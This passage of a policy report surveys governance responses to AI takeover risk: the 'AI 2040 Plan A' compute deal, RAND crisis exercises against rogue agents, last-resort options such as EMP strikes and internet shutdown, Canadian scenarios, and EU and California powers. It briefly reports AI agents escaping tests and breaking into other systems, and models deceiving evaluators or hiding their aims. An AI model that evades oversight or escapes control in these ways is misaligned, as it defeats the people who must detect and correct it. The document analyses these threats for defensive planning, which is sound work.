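The owners then have to move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites" in the plan. Each country's auditors can enter the other's sites and install equipment that reveals what kind of work the chips are doing. Alexander says this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, put the initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

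After a temporary halt, training resumes in the early 2030s under a shared ceiling on how capable a model may be. Both governments raise the ceiling by the same amount at the same time. Existing companies, including OpenAI and Alibaba, still train models and sell access to them. Each of the two countries regulates its own companies and lets the other check, with no world regulator. Other countries join later in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth.

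In the mid-2030s, when AI systems can match the best human experts, the governments stop raising the ceiling. Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by then, and a government dividend supports everyone else. Huge numbers of copies of these systems spend the following years on alignment research. Nobody yet knows whether the systems are trustworthy, so safety depends on keeping them confined. Connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model through them would take decades. Guards search visitors for USB drives, and AI systems from rival companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour.

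Around 2040, once researchers are convinced the systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over a few matters, such as whether anyone may launch nuclear missiles, and work on superintelligence begins. People would choose this handover, so it would not be an AI takeover, but it would probably be just as hard to undo.

The plan also includes a way to punish a country that breaks the deal, called mutually assured compute destruction ("compute" means computing power). Each country builds new data centres where the other could easily destroy them. Kokotajlo argues for this because the world's stock of chips would keep growing during a slowdown, so if the deal broke down, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Destroying the new data centres would return both sides roughly to where they started. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher,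 complained in the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement that he and two co-authors had published a more general version of this idea in 2025. The team apologised and promised to add a footnote.

### Why the authors think the deal would run out of time

The authors think keeping the ceiling low for fifty years would be dangerous, partly because agreements of this kind break down. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals held for decades but lapsed in 2026.

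Hidden chips are the other big reason. The plan assumes that one side, probably China, hides as many chips as it can before the deal starts and uses them to train a dangerous military AI. This secret project can't easily get more chips, because every new one goes to an inspected site, but it can run experiments year after year and use any better training methods that researchers elsewhere publish. Eventually its AI systems could become good enough to improve themselves in a runaway process, known as an intelligence explosion, and give their owner a decisive military advantage. According to the plan's calculations, this would take somewhat more than ten years with 1.5% of the world's chips, so the open projects have about a decade to produce AI systems that are both safer and stronger.

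One reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years for something an open race would achieve in about one. The team answered that the secret project would have far fewer chips. In its story, a secret Chinese project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that is used for AI research, so the open projects would have about 200 times as much computing power for research as the secret one.

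The ten-year figure is less certain than it sounds. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions, quotes the supplement on secret projects. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions and remain quite uncertain. Alexander's figure of 1.5% is at least cautious, since it is just above the top of that range.

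A better training method could shorten the time a lot. Alexander writes that no such deal could work if a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone might be hiding a few of them. The plan therefore calls for AI progress to come mostly from adding chips and as little as possible from new methods. Governments can count chips and, if necessary, blow them up, but they can't take back a published method.

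### Ajeya Cotra's case for open research

Alexander's summary is mostly about chips, but Cotra, whose 2022 essay described how ordinary training could lead to a takeover, thinks the most important part of the plan is "total research transparency". Anyone could see what a researcher at an AI company can see, such as training code or a model's design, and run any experiment that researcher can run. The companies would keep secret only the weights of finished models, customer data and a few other items.

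She explains why on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, drawing on her experience at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. To report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies questions that each had an obvious connection to that risk. It could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and companies could redact whatever they chose. For months only a handful of METR staff could discuss the material, and when they did talk to others, new considerations came up at once. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

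Cotra argues that if research were open, scientists could work out together which practices are dangerous and then check whether a company was using them. The rules wouldn't have to cover every odd case in advance, because researchers at rival companies would have the knowledge and the motive to point out violations.

This would help most officials, who lack technical expertise. But Cotra calls it a very tall order, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world will have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access. Her job at METR is to set that up, so she has a stake in the fallback, but she says plainly that it would be worse.

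Open research also helps the secret projects, since they can read what everyone else publishes. The team replies that companies would invest less in new methods if they had to give them away, so fewer would appear. A reader who had interviewed Romeo Dean, a member of the team, says Dean conceded that openness would not be enough and that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing research. It is also hard to decide which work counts as AI research. Buteau argues in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that a broad definition would be hard to enforce and a narrow one easy to avoid.

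### Plans B, C, D and S

The authors also sketch the alternatives. Under Plan B, "Fight China", the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time. Plan C, "Burn the Lead", resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the company that is ahead uses its lead to work on safety. Plan D is the race to superintelligence, and Zvi thinks the world is still mostly on it. Plan S, "Shut It All Down", stops the development of more capable AI. The authors sympathise with Plan S, but they think that few governments would accept it and that it would eventually collapse and the race would resume.

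Plans B and C don't need Beijing's consent, so officials could start on them more easily than on Plan A. An American president could probably order sabotage sooner than any other step in the plans, since intelligence agencies exist partly for such work. But sabotage may be among the worst options because it might start a war, which Marsh feared even from an attempt to build a long American lead.

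### What a president could start alone

Plan A is much clearer than *AI 2027* about what officials should do, and it gives them a list of actions, with supplements. The list is vague mainly about the capability ceiling, whose level the two governments would have to negotiate as they went along.

No single office could carry out the plan. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the story's president acts like the head of a machine. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls laws and money, courts protect property, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. But Kokotajlo compares the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which hundreds of officials who didn't trust each other stayed in constant contact. A president could begin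 that kind of contact without anyone else's approval at home.

The table separates the parts of the deal by what they would need.

| Part of the deal | What a president could start alone | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Control of new chips | Tighter export licences and better records of where American chips go | Beijing, Taiwan and other governments with chip factories |
| Finding existing chips | A search by intelligence agencies | Beijing's own declarations, for a complete count |
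| Inspected data centres | Prototypes of the equipment, if an agency has the money | Finished equipment, probably a law, and Beijing |
| Open research | Little beyond asking companies | Probably a law, and Beijing |
| Shared capability ceiling | Talks | Beijing, a law that binds American companies, and an agreed way to measure capability |
| Safe superintelligence in 2040 | Grants for alignment research | A method that nobody has yet |

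The equipment may take longer than Alexander suggests. Dave Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track.

Locating chips is the part of Plan A closest to a usable remedy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends much the same first steps and says which agencies should take them. It wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing power without other countries' help, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, to track sales of American chips. But IFP wants to extend the American lead, while Plan A would largely give it up. Anthropic, in a post with two scenarios for 2028, also argues for using export controls to stay ahead of China. A president could therefore order a search for chips before deciding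 whether to make a deal with China or try to beat it. That makes the search easier to start, but it may not lead to the deal Kokotajlo hopes for.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. His smaller proposals include chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, more AI expertise in government, and a limit, perhaps 20%, on the share of a company's computing power that goes into research, with the rest serving customers. In response to Vice President Vance's worry about pausing alone, he argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing down in the United States would also slow China.

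Anthropic's account partly supports him. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale extraction of abilities from American models. A follower that relies on copying slows down when there is less to copy, but it also catches up, and nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would move once they had caught up. Going first seems defensible for a year or two but much riskier for ten.

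Officials could tell whether most of the deal was working, since inspectors can count chips and read the monitoring equipment, but these checks would not cover chips the inspectors had failed to find.

### Would either government agree?

The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. Rodriguez and Cox give their odds of it or something like it happening as 5–20%, and Dave Friedman quotes a range of 3–15% from individual authors. He also reports their estimate that the agreement, once made, would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

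He thinks even these figures leave out the main difficulty, which is how to divide the gains. Plan A offers Beijing access to American methods, time for Chinese companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But a deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. He argues that inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but can't give it a reason to continue when its leaders or its relative strength change.

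The argument for Chinese consent is that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. One reader objected that the deal might make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer, but Xi Jinping and his circle would lose power at home and abroad. Another reader replied that the leaders would be in more danger if America won, and might even lose their lives. That may be right, but only leaders who expect superintelligence soon would reason that way. The same reader said that the Chinese government, like the American one, seems to see AI as merely an important economic and military technology.

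Zvi concedes that if China would accept only equality and America only superiority, there may be no deal both could sign. His general answer is that politics can change very quickly. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted that within months the Trump administration would send out trillions of dollars in pandemic relief with Congress's approval.

The pandemic is a helpful comparison, but Covid filled hospitals, so nobody in Congress had to take the danger on trust. Kokotajlo mainly fears a misaligned system that hides its aims, and that danger might never cause the alarm his plan needs. Cyberattacks and job losses could cause that alarm instead, as they do in the story, but frightened voters might ask for something other than his plan. One reader of the announcement thought a government takeover of the AI companies would be more popular than any deal with China.

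### The threat may not be real

Many critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that the whole scenario seemed so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. He described "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't, with each side baffled by the other. Zvi reasonably answers that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming should oppose Plan A and say so. He thinks Lee is wrong but admits he hasn't found an argument that persuades doubters.

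The disagreement matters because the plan would do harm if Lee turned out to be right. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, concluded that its restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Zvi replies that democracies restricted people more during Covid and the world wars without becoming dictatorships. That is a reasonable answer for measures that end with an emergency, but a weaker one for monitoring meant to last a decade or more.

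Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin says he doesn't know which camp is right. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could accept because they expect the events never to happen, and worried people because they expect them to happen. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since people have carried on past earlier warning signs with almost no hesitation. A trigger written into law might hold up better than a promise, and officials would not have to settle a dispute between experts during a crisis.

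### Soares and the case for a shutdown

Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, praised Plan A as the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He argues that people who used AI systems to help with alignment would probably get wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that building superintelligence with anything like present methods is hopeless and everyone should back off, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still sees some value in trying, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

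Kokotajlo is closer to this view than one might expect. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow Plan A, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He also says that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, which seems to conflict with the ten-year limit that hidden chips impose. The team answers that by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring would make it confident that no secret project existed. Nobody has built those tools to that standard, so the longer pause depends on an invention, just as the deal itself depends on the monitoring equipment.

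One reader proposed a tougher shutdown, in which both countries would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding would take ten to twenty years, which would leave time to negotiate another. He had little faith in governments' ability to slow research by regulating methods, and he illustrated this with a hypothetical story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training technique. Academics warn an American agency of 200 people, which is also handling complaints that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time the agency has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. Months later, when signs appear that it makes models more deceptive, the president is dealing with a war. The reader guessed that such regulation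 would slow progress by a factor of two at most. He trusted governments much more to control chips and factories, because they are physical objects.

This is a strong point, and the AI Futures Project answered that the proposal might well be as good as Plan A or better. The team worries that a hidden stock of chips would matter more if the rest had been destroyed. But a president who struggled to persuade Congress to inspect data centres would hardly find it easier to blow up chip factories, and the reader himself expected a huge stock market crash.

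### Forecast and hope

In *Selective Optimism*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of the plan for the authors, argues that the story mixes what they want with what they expect. Readers therefore can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Zvi reports that many readers had this trouble, and Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, pointed to a supplement that sorts the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Ngo also wanted the dates removed, because he expected people to seize on 2040 and miss the details. Zvi thinks there is no good solution, because a story has to follow one path and critics would have mocked a plan without dates.

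A supplement is a poor remedy for government officials, who are among the busiest readers. Charlie Bullock, who liked the plan, joked that he would start his next draft bill with a 25,000-word novella set in Victorian London. Much work went into making Beijing's behavior believable, but the rules of the exercise assumed a wise American president. The story is therefore least realistic about American politics, which officials in Washington can influence far more than Chinese politics.

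Some of the authors' allies think a partial version of the plan would still be worth having. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that verification and strong transparency would go a long way even if governments did the rest badly. Dave Friedman, the harshest of the detailed critics, also wants to begin with limited steps. He suggests crisis hotlines, notification of large data centres, common tests for a few catastrophic abilities, human control of nuclear weapons and some relief from export controls in return for cooperation. Officials on both sides could start on several of these under their existing powers, though none of these steps would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

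### Readers in government

Alexander says the team moved the division of the galaxies out of the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. In the discussion of further research, one team member favoured taking the plan to the Trump administration as well as to any later one. He thought governments would become more willing as AI affected more people's lives, but that by then it might be too late.

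Zvi's survey of reactions quotes forecasters, bloggers and staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but nobody speaking for a government. That absence is weak evidence of official indifference, since he collected mostly public posts from the first days, and officials seldom comment on fiction on social media. Even Vance mentioned *AI 2027* only in passing, in an interview. Kokotajlo did not count on a response, but he told Axios that it was still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

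## What could officials do once a takeover had begun?

Nearly all the remedies in takeover scenarios are ways to prevent a takeover. The scenarios contain much less guidance for a president who learns that an AI system nobody controls is already loose. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have tried to fill this gap by asking officials and analysts to act out such a crisis.

### Four groups and one cyberattack

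*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a role-play that RAND ran four times within two months, starting in the spring of 2025. Each run lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many kinds of people. The 10 to 16 players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator acts as the national security adviser. After an expert briefs them on the events, the players discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president.

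The story is set in late 2025 or early 2026, and the players assume that technology and politics have changed little by then. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. The government now knows that the attackers were AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) and that no human controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

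The four sessions had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players, or fifty in all if nobody played twice. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held or still held senior leadership posts. RAND invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, almost half of them junior. All 11 players in the fourth session were current or former officials, but the third session had only one official and nine junior analysts.

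### Three suspects and three responses

In the first turn, every group argued about who had launched the attack, because each suspect called for a different response. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to head off a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading.

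A president can't prepare to fight China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation. A wrong guess could start a war with the country whose help mattered most, while the agents went on spreading.

The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In every session, players wanted to shut down the riskiest of these machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether anyone could coordinate a shutdown. The companies that make and run the machines would have to help, and many are abroad. Some players suggested building physical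 off switches into the machines, while others worried about security and civil rights.

The players also disagreed about what to tell the public. Two of the groups discussed this at length without settling it. Some players thought the danger might justify something like civil defence, with citizens destroying robots that could threaten them. Others replied that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed in order to recover.

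In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Many players thought existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread this far.

Smith and colleagues list three missing capabilities that the players put first:

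- a team that can rapidly analyse AI models and cyberattacks, to work out what has happened, who or what did it, and how to counter it;
- critical infrastructure that can survive a large attack, with secure communications and backup systems;
- a detailed response plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down.

Every group also wanted a private channel to Beijing for this danger, opened in advance so both sides would know how to use it.

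### What fifty players can and can't show

The exercise is good evidence about gaps in what officials can do. If people who have run departments can't think of a way to shut down a fleet of delivery robots, there may well be none, or at least none they would remember in time. The four groups differed a lot in experience, so their shared request for a way to shut machines down is some evidence of a gap.

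Even so, the players had two hours and no preparation, whereas a real cabinet secretary has lawyers and technical staff who might know of a power or tool that the players overlooked. RAND's method may also have influenced the list. The researchers designed the scenario to emphasise loss of control, and their notetakers recorded needs that players only implied as well as those they stated. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Most of the people it invited dealt with AI or had shown an interest in it, so they were probably readier than other officials to accept the premise. The centre that ran the exercise receives gifts from donors who worry about AI, such as Jaan Tallinn, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

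The exercise's biggest limitation is that it didn't test whether the players' choices would have worked. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the agents had spread worldwide by the second turn no matter what the players did in the first. The exercise therefore can't show how likely such an attack is or whether a rapid analysis team would have helped. With only 17 officials, it also can't show what the American government as a whole would do. RAND plans further runs in which players have some of the missing capabilities or criticise a ready-made plan. Those would be more useful to an official deciding what to fund.

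### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers on the exercise, went on to examine the most drastic ideas. He told Vox that in discussions of such disasters "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of them, chosen because they could reach the whole world and the United States might be able to use them quickly without anyone's permission. They are for the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the globe, or soon will, and imminently threatens humanity and the government's survival.

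The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer thinks the amount of damage is highly uncertain, since buildings shield the equipment inside them and there is no practical way to test the effect. The pulse could also cripple power grids and communications, which people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack on them and retaliate. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

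The second option is to shut down the global internet, which would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. But the internet has very few central points of failure, and many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States. Hospitals, banks, traffic systems and armed forces depend on it, so a shutdown would do great harm. A clever AI might also find other ways to spread and communicate. Even a fully successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from every infected machine without the internet to coordinate the work.

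The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a second kind would find and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the other two and would do less damage, but it is still highly speculative. If the makers of the second kind restrict it enough to keep control, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, and if they don't, they may have a second rogue AI. But it could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to take whatever computing power it could find.

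Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis is of the utmost importance. He also concludes that governments should coordinate and plan in advance. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it leaves out other drastic measures that might be worth studying.

These options show why it helps to judge usability and adequacy separately. A president could order the nuclear explosions more easily than most of the steps in *AI 2040: Plan A*. But the order would be close to the worst any president could give, and it would probably also fail the fourth question, since a rival's retaliation could defeat its purpose.

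Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, though he notes that they would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets. Officials' options therefore depend heavily on how early anyone notices the takeover. They can act without doing much damage while the AI is running in a few known buildings, but may have only terrible options once it has copied itself around the world.

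In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection depends mostly on the companies' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently during tests. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. The lack of a threshold matters more now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported, in 2026, that their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

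### The workshop in Ottawa

The Canadian government held its own exercise on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, hosted the one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry took part. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports the results.

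RAND's players managed one crisis, while the Ottawa participants considered five versions of the year 2030. In the mildest, AI has barely improved since the mid-2020s, and the main dangers come from people misusing it. In the second, AI is very capable but doesn't quite match humans at everything, and nobody knows whether a breakthrough is close. In the third and fourth, humans control superintelligent systems, and the dangers are war between the owners or tyranny by a single owner. In the fifth, nobody controls the superintelligence, and it eventually destroys or disempowers humanity.

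Cass-Beggs and da Mota say governments must prepare for all of these, including the arrival of AI at or above human level within five years. They think it would be irresponsible to have no plans even if the chance of this were only 5%. In their view, once a rogue superintelligence can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it. They also point out that in its early stages, such a system might escape detection and talk people out of acting until it had grown too strong. They therefore mainly recommend prevention, which requires binding international agreement, at least between the leading AI powers.

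Their second-best measures are closer to what RAND's players wanted. They recommend ways of detecting a rogue system early, and joint international emergency plans for isolating or destroying the data centre where the system runs and, if necessary, shutting down the internet. To keep society going during a long shutdown, they want analogue backups, copies of essential knowledge, critical systems with no connection to outside networks, and stockpiles of resources. They also list "citizen defence brigades", which RAND's players could not agree on.

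Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort all their proposals into two groups. The "no regrets" measures, such as better defences against cyberattacks, monitoring of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful in most futures. The "necessary bets", which include the stockpiles, the brigades and the off switches, are useful mainly in one. They suggest carrying out both groups at once, whereas a cautious government would carry out the first and only plan for the second. They consider the cost modest compared with the danger, which is easier to accept for backups than for brigades.

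Canada's government helped host the workshop, but that does not mean it adopted these recommendations. The scenarios came from a background paper that CIGI sent out beforehand, and the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of everyone who attended. Cass-Beggs directs a CIGI programme that aims to advance international governance of AI, so he unsurprisingly recommends it. Like Zvi, he and da Mota think politics can change quickly, and they say this is why they did not limit the proposals to what was politically feasible at the time.

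Canada then published a national AI strategy in June 2026. RAS-NSA (2026), a Canadian network of security scholars, says the strategy doesn't address security and military questions, apart from some support for sovereign capabilities. Eom (2026), in *AI for All, Security for Whom?*, gives a slightly different account, in which words such as "trust" and "protection" appear on nearly every page but billions of dollars go to computing power, talent and Canadian companies. One contributor to RAS-NSA's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* still cites the Ottawa exercise as a reason for the government to prepare. Da Mota is also among the four contributors, so the idea is still coming from the same small circle. Officials may be preparing in ways they don't publish, but the public record suggests that the one-day exercise had little effect on the strategy.

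### Buying the response in advance

In both exercises, the remedies that officials could realistically use come before the crisis. A vaccine stockpile also has to be built beforehand. After reading *The Cobra Event*, Clinton had time to ask Congress for money, but a health secretary who orders vaccine on the first day of an outbreak is too late. A stockpile works no matter who released the germ, just as backup systems work whether the attacker is China, a criminal gang or an AI.

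The response plan does well on the five questions. Officials would write the plan and rehearse it, and the National Security Council's staff could start on it. Governments already know how to plan for emergencies, and no rival has to agree. An official can see that a plan exists, but that is weak evidence of readiness. RAND's exercise suggests a better check, which is to give the plan to a new group of players and see where they get stuck. The plan would also have to specify what event triggers it and who decides that the event has occurred.

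Technical staff are harder to get. A government can create posts, but RAND's players noted that most of the talent works in private companies. They couldn't decide whether the government needed its own team or a standing arrangement with the AI laboratories. An arrangement would be faster to set up, but the company helping to investigate might be the one that built the escaped system. Officials need technical expertise outside cyberattacks too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario in the same series, in which an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Those players also had to judge technical claims, and wanted the government to be able to do so quickly.

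Hardening infrastructure costs the most, and because the infrastructure has many owners, no single office can order all of it. Robots are especially difficult. RAND has warned in a separate paper that a software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. It found few, if any, comprehensive restrictions on what robots can do that wouldn't also hurt the economy. But officials can start with the systems the government owns and measure their progress by counting the backups they install.

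The channel to Beijing is the only item that needs a rival's consent, and asking a rival to agree to a way of talking is a much smaller request than asking it to limit training.

Preparation also has a political advantage, because officials can support it without first deciding whether Kokotajlo or his critics are right. An official who thinks AI takeover is nonsense can still want power stations that withstand Chinese hackers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a strategy on a similar idea. They propose avoiding strategic disaster whatever happens, rather than trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise argues that resilience should be at the core of American AI strategy.

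It is much less clear how far preparation would help against a takeover. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if defenders could stop a superintelligence at the moment it tried to do harm, they would be safe from a misaligned system and also from a dictator or company using an obedient one. Few other remedies cover both threats. But this would be difficult, because defences that keep out today's hackers may be of little use against a system far better at finding weaknesses.

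RAND's scenario also makes the defenders' job easier, because its rogue agents kill people and seize factories within a week, so everyone knows there is an emergency. Agent-4 and its successors in *AI 2027* give no such warning. Officials would see no reason to use a response plan until the end, and by then they would be asking the AI what to do. Preparation would therefore probably help most against an early, clumsy system that acts before it is strong enough to win.

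## Which legal powers over AI companies do officials hold, and which have they used?

By December 2026 several governments held legal powers over frontier developers that did not exist, or were not yet in force, when *AI 2027* came out. They had an early occasion to use them in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at two companies escaped their tests and got into other organisations' computers. A power to question a company is much less useful than a power to stop it, so it matters who may act under each law, what has to happen first and what a company risks by refusing.

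### The European Commission

The strongest powers belong to the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. They must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and they must assess and reduce the large-scale dangers it poses, which the act calls systemic risks. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

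The European Commission's AI Office handles enforcement. In guidance on what would change in August 2026, the Commission called technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue much as before. It may use its legal powers where these discussions fall short.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials may ask a company for documents and information, but must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers aren't enough, its *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel of independent scientists that advises on the EU AI Act.

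The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted thirteen days before the powers took effect, allows inspectors evaluating a model to ask for its source code, its weights (the adjustable numbers that make it up) and access to the machines it runs on. They can ask for everything the company's own employees can reach, and can make the company switch off any logging that would let it watch what they do. METR's staff had less access and had to settle for narrow questions and edited answers.

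Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce a danger found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and the company appears to have broken the act, the Commission can order it to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

Article 93 uses the word "request", but the European Commission can fine a company that refuses. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to a company that gives misleading information or keeps inspectors out. The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, and the EU's Court of Justice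 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

An order to keep a model off the European market does well on the five questions for a usable remedy. It is specific, one institution can issue it, it requires neither a new technique nor a rival's consent, and anyone can check whether the model is still on sale.

A ban on selling a model in Europe would be much less adequate against a takeover, because the dangerous model in a takeover story is often not for sale. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 inside its own data centres, and a sales ban would not affect that use. The power to demand that a company reduce a risk might cover such models, but only if the act applies to what a company does with a model before selling it, which lawyers dispute.

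The AI Office is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In Agence Europe, Pisonero Hernández counted 40 people working on AI safety out of the office's 140. A team of that size can probably inspect one company thoroughly but would struggle to inspect several at once.

### California, New York and Illinois

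California's main law on frontier developers is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the law requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. As Newsom signed it, a developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

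On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the auditing of AI companies. AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of auditors. After 1 January 2029, nobody may carry out the audits the law covers without registering, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors with a state credential.

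Auditors may not audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their judgement, or evaluate their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. But neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that developers can do business in California without an audit, though having one may reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm.

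OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be adding its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. A company that expects customers or courts to ask for an audit might reasonably want the state to decide first who counts as an auditor.

Newsom went further nine days later with an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year and convened experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier developers and of a "kill switch" that the government would verify. In 2024 he had vetoed a broader bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. He would probably still need the legislature to make a kill switch mandatory.

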